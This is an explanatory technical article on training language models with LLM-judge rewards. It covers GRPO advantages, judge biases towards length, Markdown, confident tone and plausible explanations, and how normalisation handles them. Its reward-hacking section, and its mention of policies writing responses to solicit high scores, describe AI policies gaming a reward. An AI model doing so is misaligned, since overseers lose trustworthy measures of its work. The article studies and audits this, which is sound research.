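# Using a language-model judge as a training reward: bias towards verbose, plausible reasoning and how to audit it

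## How does a language model's grade become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning is one of the standard ways to train a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to a prompt, some procedure scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. In many training runs, a language model called the judge reads and scores each response.

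Judges have measurable biases, such as favouring long answers, and a policy trained on their grades can learn to do whatever earns a high grade. How much it learns this depends partly on the steps that turn a grade into an update, which are simple enough to follow number by number.

### Why use a judge at all?

For some tasks, a short program can score responses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the reward is 1 if the response's answer is equivalent to the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has worked well for mathematics and code.

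No program can reliably check the quality of a short story or a reply to a worried patient. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that training in these areas therefore still relies on a reward model or a judge.

Some questions fall between these two cases because they have a right answer that people can phrase in many ways. "1/2", "0.5" and "half of them" may all be correct, but a program that compares strings will accept only one. A judge whose prompt includes the right answer can decide whether the response matches it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a judge of this general kind did better than a rule-based checker on reasoning questions whose answers are hard to verify mechanically. Unlike a grade for the short story, the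 judge's decision here is either correct or incorrect.

### One training step

The main experiment by Liu and colleagues is a good example of the loop. They trained three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on about 117,000 user instructions, using judges they had fine-tuned for the purpose.

A step starts with one instruction, and the policy samples eight responses to it with enough randomness that they differ. Each response is a rollout, and the eight together are the group. The training code then pastes each rollout into a separate judge prompt. The prompt contains the user's instruction, the response, rules that stress precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and a request for a whole-number grade from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues also added a rule against responses written to solicit a high score, because policies in their preliminary runs had started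 to produce them.

Grading takes a lot of compute. When the judges reasoned before grading, Liu and colleagues used as many machines to host the judge as to train the policy, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

#### Reading off an expected score

A language model doesn't produce a grade directly. It produces a probability for every possible next token, and the obvious thing is to take the most probable grade and discard the rest. Liu and colleagues instead use the expected score,

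$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the judge's probability for grade $x$, rescaled so that the ten grades sum to 1.

Suppose that for rollout A the judge assigns a probability of 5% to a grade of 6, 60% to 7 and 35% to 8. The expected score is 7.3. For rollout B it assigns 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, so the expected score is 7.1. Both rollouts would get a 7 if only the most likely grade counted, but the expected score ranks A above B.

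Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. In one of their cases, two AI agents each tried to speed up a slow database query. One checked its new query against the original on the real database. The other did not, and failed the task. The researchers had a judge compare the two attempts 100 times.

| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Correct attempt lower |
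|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable grade, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 grades | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected score on the same five-point scale removes the ties, but it ranked the failed attempt higher in 31 runs out of 100, which the plain grade never did. This matters for a training reward because tied rollouts give the policy no signal to favour either one, while an expected score nearly always favours one, sometimes the wrong one. The expected score seems to be worth this risk on a broader sample of command-line tasks, where the plain judge tied on 26.7% of pairs and the expected score ranked 74.7% of pairs correctly from a single evaluation. Kwok and colleagues also average repeated gradings of the same response, which reduces the random part of the judge's error but not its bias.

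#### From score to advantage

The expected score is the raw judge score, $r_i$ for rollout $i$. Most of the runs in this literature turn it into an update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced to save memory. The older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with its own group:

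$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and $A_i$ is the advantage. For example, a group of four might contain A and B from above and two weaker rollouts, with a group mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of about 1.23.

| Rollout | Raw judge score | Minus group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
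| A | 7.3 | +1.3 | +1.05 |
| B | 7.1 | +1.1 | +0.89 |
| C | 5.2 | −0.8 | −0.65 |
| D | 4.4 | −1.6 | −1.30 |

The update makes the policy more likely to repeat a rollout that scored above its group's average, which has a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat one that scored below, which has a negative advantage. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. If all four rollouts are wrong, A still gets +1.05 and the policy still moves towards it. Nor does the advantage distinguish between the parts of a response: in the basic form of GRPO, every token in the rollout receives the same value. If rollout A contains one decisive step and three paragraphs of padding, the update reinforces the padding along with the step. (Over many groups this may wash out, provided that padding is no more common in the high-scoring rollouts than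 in the low-scoring ones.)

*OR Else* (2026), a paper on update rules, adds a small constant to the denominator so that a group with nearly identical scores doesn't cause a division by zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division also gives extra weight to prompts on which the rollouts score much alike, because a small denominator inflates the advantages. Some implementations leave the division out, but this weakens the training signal from hard prompts where only a few rollouts succeed. The subtraction and division also cancel some of the judge's errors.

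#### The update

The update raises or lowers the probability of each token in each rollout, in proportion to the advantage. Two methods are commonly used to limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to shift a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its old value. A second term penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually its own starting point. It measures the drift as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Shao and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.04 and sampled 64 rollouts per question. Liu and colleagues set it to zero by default, having found that it didn't help. The updated policy then writes rollouts for the next batch of prompts, and the judge grades those.

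### What the judge reads and what it returns

The loop works with almost any source of scores, and "judge" covers several rather different ones.

The older source of the training signal is a scalar reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the usual way to build one, which is to take a language model, add an output layer that produces a single number, and train it to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. A language-model judge instead writes a verdict in words or digits, sometimes after reasoning, and a developer can change what it rewards by editing its prompt. The two can be hard to distinguish. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned some of their judges to grade immediately, without reasoning, and such a judge behaves much like a reward model when its expected score is used as the grade. Their most thorough reasoning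 judges wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning on average before each grade.

It also matters whether the judge has something to compare the response with. A reference-free judge sees only the question and the response, while a reference-based judge also sees the correct answer or, in open-ended tasks, a good example response. Shi and colleagues tested the difference with 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preference labels. The judges agreed with the human choice 73.7% of the time with the researchers' own reference-free prompt, and 79.1% with a reference and instructions on how to use it. Much of the gain came from the instructions, since an earlier prompt that supplied the same kind of reference with little guidance reached only 74.0%. The references were responses by a stronger model, GPT-4o, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a verified answer to a mathematics problem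 would help. They also come from a fixed test set, where no policy was adapting to the judge.

**Single scores, comparisons and rubrics.** The loop above scores each rollout on its own. A pairwise judge instead reads two rollouts and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues reward each rollout according to the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beats. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the group size. In Liu and colleagues' runs, pairwise training took roughly six times as long. The choice of format also affects what the policy learns, because the two formats can disagree. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that some judges score one answer higher on its own but prefer the other in a direct comparison, and that some change their preference when the two answers swap places.

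A rubric is a written list of criteria included in the judge prompt, and it works with either format. When Liu and colleagues gave an untuned 14-billion-parameter model rubrics written for each instruction, its agreement with a much stronger judge rose from 41.7 to 60.9, where 100 is perfect agreement. After fine-tuning, rubrics raised agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7. Kwok and colleagues grade each criterion separately and average the scores. For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. The average ranked 78.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for the individual criteria.

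A judge can grade the final answer, the reasoning that leads to it, or both. Shao and colleagues tried two schemes with trained reward models. Outcome supervision gives each rollout one score at the end. Process supervision scores every reasoning step and normalises those scores across the group. Each token then receives the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it, so the training signal can vary within a rollout.

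Kwok and colleagues combine a program and a judge. In their mathematics runs the reward for a rollout is

$$r_i = r_{\text{correct},i} + r_{\text{format},i} + \beta\, r_{\text{reasoning},i},$$

where the last term is the judge's score for the reasoning and $\beta$ sets its weight. The reason for the extra term lies in the advantage formula. Early in training all the rollouts for a hard problem may be wrong, every correctness reward is then 0, and the group teaches the policy nothing. The judge's score restores a difference between them. The policy reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer steps, averaged over three runs, which is a modest gain. But consider what happens in exactly those groups. Since every answer is wrong, the judge's opinion of the reasoning decides (formatting aside) which wrong rollout the update reinforces.

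### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the designers meant the reward to measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this in a form that suits judges. They write the judge's score as a sum of three parts,

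$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Hacking is then a stretch of training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. The trouble in practice is that the training log records only $J$.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that, when the policy can be any stochastic policy, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. The result shows what is possible in principle, but it doesn't predict how soon a particular policy will raise the proxy in a way that lowers the true reward.

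Gao and colleagues had measured how the gap opens for scalar reward models. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for the truth (the "gold" model), used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. They called this over-optimisation, and fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with

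$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight above). Larger proxies and more preference data softened the decline.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since reported that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the allowed KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Further optimisation therefore soon stops increasing the achievable gain unless there are more comparisons. Liu and colleagues found the same rise and fall with language-model judges that grade without reasoning first. Most of the policies ended near the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained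 them, while their scores from a stronger judge dropped.

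## What do language-model judges over-value in written reasoning?

A judge's biases exist before it is used for training, so researchers can measure them on fixed responses. They usually do this with matched edits, which change one surface feature of a response and keep its content. If the score changes, that feature is the likely cause. The features that come up repeatedly are length, formatting, confident tone and a plausible explanation. A judge's scores can depend heavily on one of these and hardly at all on another, though discussions of "verbosity bias" often group them together.

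*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. The benchmark is built from pairs of responses that people had already ranked. For each stylistic feature, a model rewrote the worse response to add the feature and the better response to weaken or remove it. A stronger model then checked that the better response was still better. The figures below show, for five of the 18 judges, the share of originally correct choices that became wrong after the rewrite.

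| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 (fine-tuned to judge) | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |

Some of these changes are instability rather than bias. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. GPT-3.5-Turbo's changed 1,087 and 118 times respectively, a much clearer shift in one direction. However, the figures probably understate the bias, because the stronger model's check removed 209 of the 500 length pairs, and pairs whose padding misled that model were likely to be among them.

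### Length

Longer answers are often better because they contain more, so a test of length bias has to separate padding from content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a model expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a comprehensive one cut to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better.

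All five judges in the study preferred the complete answer to the cut one in at least 88% of pairs. On the padded pairs, their preferences differed by model family. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. With 50 pairs, Claude's score is a net difference of six verdicts, which is weak evidence that it favours short answers. The gap between Claude and Llama is 28 verdicts, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

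The bias also varies with the judge's ability. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges on LLMBar, a set of response pairs in which the worse response has some superficial appeal. They tested each judge with the same harmless padding text. The measured bias was 0.547 for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B picked the better response in only 46.3% of the unpadded pairs, which is worse than chance.

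Reasoning before the verdict seems to help as well. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had a model make the worse response in each pair wordier. As the judge, Qwen3-4B had a consistency score of 73.9 when it answered immediately and 83.5 when it reasoned first. Reasoning also made this judge more accurate on unedited pairs, so some of the gain may have little to do with length.

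### Formatting

Soumik also compared answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. Averaged over both orders of presentation, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. This preference was larger than the length bias for every judge except Llama.

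Judges would be right to prefer headings and lists if these made an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to choose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with strong preferences chose it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. Two annotators are very few, but the gap between them and the four judges is wide enough that readability is unlikely to explain all of those judges' preference.

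Formatting bias doesn't seem to fade in stronger judges the way length bias does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model than Flash, had a slightly stronger preference for Markdown. On JudgeBiasBench, formatting changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices about twice as often as length did.

### Confident tone

JudgeBiasBench (Zhou and colleagues) includes one of the few controlled tests of tone. In its example, the sentence "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" is paired with a correct answer that plainly states the reverse. The more capable general-purpose judges were fairly robust, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi-K2, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 changing between 6% and 12% of their correct choices. The four models fine-tuned specifically for judging changed 26% to 68%.

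In this test, the rewriting model also removes confidence from the better response, so some of the effect may be a penalty for hedging. That penalty can be reasonable, because a writer who hedges may be less sure of the facts. But a language model can easily word any claim confidently.

### A plausible explanation

A reasoning reward depends most directly on how the judge responds to an explanation. In October 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using 14 judges that can read images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set had 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to make models invent details.

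The researchers kept the answer fixed and varied the text beside it. A plain justification was a short account, written afterwards, of why the answer was right. A chain of thought was the reasoning that a model had produced along with the answer. Persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, such as expert endorsement, flattery and threats. The averages over the 14 judges were:

| Text beside the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
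|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. They also rejected fewer right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the change.

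#### A lower bar or a weaker eye?

There are two ways for a judge to start accepting more wrong answers. It may have lowered its bar for everything, or it may have become worse at telling right from wrong. Cai and colleagues separated these with two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})]$$

CRR is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and IRR is the share of right answers that it rejects. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and lower rates become negative. A larger $d'$ means the judge is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily, whether or not they are right.

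As a rough example using the table's averages, $z(0.424)$ is −0.19 and $z(0.233)$ is −0.73 without an explanation, so $d'$ is 0.54 and $c$ is −0.46. With a chain of thought, the two values are −0.57 and −1.19, so $d'$ is about 0.62 and $c$ is −0.88. The bar drops a lot, but the ability to discriminate hardly changes. Cai and colleagues calculated this separately for each judge and found the same pattern. The average change in $c$ was between −0.39 and −0.45, while the change in $d'$ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

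So an explanation in effect lowers the pass mark, but only for answers that come with a convincing one. If some rollouts in a training group have more convincing explanations than others, the judge would grade them by different standards.

#### Does any text do?

Two controls suggest that text that merely sounds like reasoning doesn't make judges more lenient. A fixed, vacuous passage beginning "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors" made the judges slightly stricter, raising $c$ by 0.08. A chain of thought borrowed from a different question raised $c$ by 0.95 and caused judges to reject far more right answers. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation, it accepted 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% when the vacuous passage was added.

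On average, techniques with more persuasive rhetoric did not lower the judges' rejection rates any further. Three models rated how much rhetoric each technique contained, and the ratings did not correlate with the size of the drop. The judges responded to specific support for the answer they were judging.

The size of the effect varied widely between judges. InternVL3.5-8B rejected 41.7% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 10.4% when they came with a plain justification. Rejection rates fell by about 20 percentage points on average for the open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna rejected fewer on a separate set of images.

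The main experiment may also understate the effect on a training rollout, because it separated the answer from the explanation, while a rollout usually combines them. When Cai and colleagues combined them in a single response, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main experiment.

#### Text-only questions

Questions about images are a special case because the judge has to weigh words against a picture. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) ran a similar comparison on text in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions, 23.2% of them correctly. Judges then assessed the same answers with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. The paper reports the results as shares of all answers, which the table converts into error rates. A judge's false-positive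 rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right rejected, answer only | Right rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

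The reasoning made wrong answers look right to the weaker judges. Stronger judges found mistakes in the reasoning and accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected many more right ones. Some of those right answers may have come with faulty reasoning. That would be a reasonable ground for rejecting them if the task were to grade the reasoning, but the task was to grade the answers.

The strong judges' resistance depended on which model wrote the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning instead, every judge accepted more answers with the reasoning than without it. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's mistaken reasoning is more convincing.

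In mathematics, the same problem can look like an improvement. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, showing the reasoning to the Qwen3-8B judge raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%. But the judge also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning. Its accuracy rose because it accepted nearly every answer, and 94% of the answers were right.

Tu and colleagues also edited the reasoning without changing the answers. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. On a factual question set, this cut the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 91.0% to 61.0% when the statements came at the start and to 86.0% when they came at the end. GPT-4o's acceptance fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and 39.2%, respectively. Making all four statements false lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance further, to 47.6% and 76.2%, but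 had no consistent extra effect on GPT-4o. Acceptance therefore seems to depend largely on whether the reasoning flows, particularly at the beginning.

### Do causal connectors count as evidence?

A causal connector is a word or phrase such as "because", "therefore" or "this implies" that presents one statement as following from another. It can assert a link that the content doesn't support. Compare these two passages:

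- 91 is odd. It does not end in 5. It is prime.
- 91 is odd. It does not end in 5. Therefore, it is prime.

Both passages are wrong, because 91 is 7 × 13. The one with "therefore" also wrongly infers that a number is prime because it is odd and doesn't end in 5. A judge that checks whether the conclusion follows should score this passage no higher than the other, but one that treats "therefore" as a sign of good reasoning would score it higher.

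To test whether language-model judges reward connectors, one could add or remove them while keeping everything else unchanged. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the claim is a plausible hypothesis inferred from related results that don't all agree.

*Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) shows that replacing a single connector in a model's own reasoning on logic puzzles often changed its final answer. Even a replacement with a similar meaning, such as "however" for "but", led to failure in 21.7% of cases. These results concern a model writing its own reasoning, so they don't show that connectors raise the grade when a model judges someone else's work.

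*When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (2023) has the closest design. It removed connectors from the input of sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, and measured whether accuracy on language-understanding tasks changed. It didn't involve grades. Its review of work on human readers gives reason for caution, since some studies found that connectors help people understand a text, others found no effect, and at least one found harm.

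Zhou and colleagues inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between two unchanged responses, as if the second were a considered revision of the first. This turned 33.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct choices into wrong ones, but only 7.1% of Qwen3-8B's, so a few words that suggest thought can sway some judges. However, the vacuous text in the image study was full of reasoning-style language and gained no advantage. If connectors do influence judges, they probably do so only when they link real content.

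Deleting "therefore" also makes the prose choppier, and the inserted statements about the Earth's orbit show how sensitive judges are to flow. A good test would need a third version of each passage, joined with neutral words such as "and" or "also", to help separate the effect of "therefore" from the effect of flow.

### Why would a judge make these mistakes?

One explanation for the bias towards length is that judges learn it from human preference data. People often prefer the longer of two answers because it is more complete, so a model trained on their choices can learn to reward length even when it comes from padding. Singhal and colleagues highlighted such length correlations in 2023. A model could learn to favour headings or a confident tone in the same way.

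JudgeBiasBench offers some indirect support. Two of its scalar reward models, both built on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, were almost equally accurate on unedited pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%. The one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers used a larger and better-filtered set of preferences, changed 11.4% of its correct choices after the rewrites, while the other changed 23.3%. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, but it does show that accuracy on unedited pairs is a poor guide to bias.

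The other explanation is that a judge relies on how an answer looks when it can't check whether the answer is right. Tu and colleagues point out that checking a chain of reasoning is usually harder than checking the final answer, because every step needs verifying. A judge that can't check the final answer is therefore unlikely to check the reasoning well.

The image study by Cai and colleagues tested whether judges are swayed only when they can't answer a question themselves. On the main set, the judges answered only 52.1% of the questions correctly on their own, so they had some reason to rely on someone else's explanation. The study also included 70 easy questions, paired with deliberately wrong answers, on which the judges' own accuracy averaged 93.2%. Persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77% on this set, compared with a fall of 12.5 points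 on the main set. GPT-5.4 mini's rejection rate fell by 7.2 points even though it could answer 98.5% of the easy questions. Difficulty explains part of the effect, but a judge can be swayed even when it can work out the answer.

The difficulty of checking reasoning cannot explain the preference for Markdown, because the two versions have the same content. The data explanation fits better here. A more capable judge should therefore accept fewer false explanations, but it may still prefer bullet points.

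### Do several judges make fewer mistakes than one?

If a bias comes from what a model has learned, asking the same model again should produce the same mistake. Yang and colleagues tested this in their audit by sampling several verdicts from one judge and taking a majority vote.

Majority voting works well when the votes have independent errors. Five independent votes, each right 75% of the time, would produce the right verdict about 90% of the time. But the errors of repeated Qwen3 samples had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972, where 1 would mean that the samples always fail together. For the MiniMax models, the correlation was 0.664 to 0.706. Extra votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only slightly, from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

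Shared errors can come from shared ignorance as well as shared bias, and the audit doesn't distinguish between the two. Either way, the extra votes brought almost no improvement. Juries made up of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

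## Which judge errors does group normalisation remove, and which does it leave?

A judge's error affects the policy only if it remains after group normalisation turns scores into advantages. If the judge scores every rollout in a group two points too high, subtracting the group mean removes the error. But if it gives extra credit for headings and only some of the rollouts have them, the error remains, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can make it larger.

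### Errors that cancel

Suppose that a judge is too generous and also uses too narrow a range of grades. Instead of $r_i$, it gives rollout $i$ the score

$$r_i' = a + b\,r_i,$$

where $b$ is positive and $a$ and $b$ are the same for the whole group. The group mean becomes $a + b\operatorname{mean}(r)$, so $a$ drops out of every deviation from the mean:

$$r_i' - \operatorname{mean}(r') = b\,[r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)].$$

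The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation. Since every deviation is now $b$ times its old value, the standard deviation is too, and $b$ drops out of the ratio:

$$A_i' = \frac{b\,[r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)]}{b\operatorname{std}(r)} = A_i.$$

The four rollouts in the earlier worked example had scores of 7.3, 7.1, 5.2 and 4.4. A judge with $a = 3$ and $b = 0.5$ would give them 6.65, 6.55, 5.6 and 5.2. Rollout A is now 0.65 above the mean instead of 1.3, but the standard deviation has also halved, so its advantage is still 1.05.

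An error of this form is a common shift. The proof still holds if $a$ and $b$ differ from one prompt to the next. If a judge is lenient about poems and harsh about geometry, that difference does no harm, because GRPO never compares a poem's score with a geometry answer's score.

The small constant that *OR Else* adds to the denominator doesn't shrink when the judge's scores do, so $b$ cancels only approximately. If the constant were 0.0001, advantages would shrink by about 1% in a group whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, and by half in a group with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Training code also differs in whether it divides the summed squares by $G$ or by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation. The proof works for both, but in a group of four, dividing by $G-1$ makes every advantage about 13% smaller. The figures below divide by $G$, as does *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO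 Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026).

The proof also assumes that the judge's score is the whole reward. PPO usually subtracts its KL penalty from the reward, token by token. Shao and colleagues put the penalty in GRPO's loss instead, which keeps it out of the advantage. If the training code adds the judge's score to a correctness reward before normalising, $a$ still cancels but $b$ doesn't. Doubling the spread of the judge's scores then doubles their influence on the total, unless the code normalises each reward separately.

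Without the division, only $a$ cancels and $b$ multiplies every advantage, though this may have little effect. AdamW, the usual optimiser for these runs, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying all rewards by the same factor leaves AdamW's updates almost unchanged, provided that there is no KL penalty and AdamW's stabilising constant is negligible. With a KL penalty, scaling up the scores makes the penalty count for relatively less. If $b$ varies between prompts, AdamW can't correct for the variation, so prompts with widely spread scores count for more.

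### Why the order of the scores isn't enough

It would be easy to overstate this result and claim that normalisation removes any monotone shift, meaning any change that keeps the rollouts in the same order. That is false. Squaring scores between 0 and 1 keeps their order, but it changes the advantages:

| Score | Advantage | Squared score | Advantage after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.40 | 0.04 | −1.15 |
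| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.41 |
| 0.6 | +0.20 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | +1.40 | 0.81 | +1.58 |

The mean of the original scores is 0.55, so the third rollout, at 0.6, is above the mean and the update reinforces it. When the scores are squared, the mean is 0.365 and the third rollout, at 0.36, falls just below it. The update then discourages the third rollout, although the judge still ranks it second best.

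This can't happen when the scores take only two values, as with a pass/fail judge or a group of two. A straight line runs through any two points, so any increasing change to two values acts on them as a shift and a positive rescaling. In a group of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, so the advantages are +1 and −1 however far apart the scores are.

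Non-linear distortion is a realistic worry when a group has three or more distinct scores. A judge with a maximum grade of 9 may give 8.8 to a good answer and 8.9 to a far better one, while spreading mediocre answers over several points. The advantages then depend heavily on how bad the weak rollouts are and hardly at all on which of the good ones is best.

An advantage based on ranks avoids this. In the example, ranks 1 to 4 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 both before and after squaring. Only rank-based advantages are invariant to every strictly increasing change in the scores. Such a change can turn any list of scores into any other list with the same order and ties, so an invariant formula must give both lists the same advantages and can depend only on the ranks. The pairwise reward described earlier, the share of the group that a rollout beats, is rank-based as long as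 the judge's comparisons are consistent.

Ranking rollouts protects against a judge that distorts the scale of its scores, but not against one that puts the rollouts in the wrong order. It also discards the size of the gaps between scores. Neighbouring scores of 0.60 and 0.61 end up as far apart as neighbouring scores of 0.2 and 0.5, so a slight bias that swaps two nearly equal rollouts has as much effect as a large error that swaps two neighbours of very different quality.

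### Bias that varies within the group

To see what normalisation does to a bias, it helps to take the earlier formula from Wang and colleagues and tie its bias term to one feature of the response:

$$r_i = q_i + w f_i + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $q_i$ is the true quality of rollout $i$, $f_i$ is the amount of the feature it contains (its length, say, or 1 if it has headings and 0 if not), $w$ is the credit that the judge wrongly gives per unit of the feature, and $\epsilon_i$ is noise. Subtracting the group means, written with bars, gives

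$$r_i - \bar r = (q_i - \bar q) + w\,(f_i - \bar f) + (\epsilon_i - \bar\epsilon).$$

The middle term is zero for every rollout only if $w$ is zero or all the rollouts have the same amount of the feature. Otherwise the bias remains. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove it, because it divides quality and bias by the same number.

Suppose the scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 above were accurate, but the judge adds 0.5 to the worst rollout because it is nicely formatted. The scores become 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.675. The worst rollout's deviation from the mean goes from −0.35 to +0.025, so the update now slightly reinforces it.

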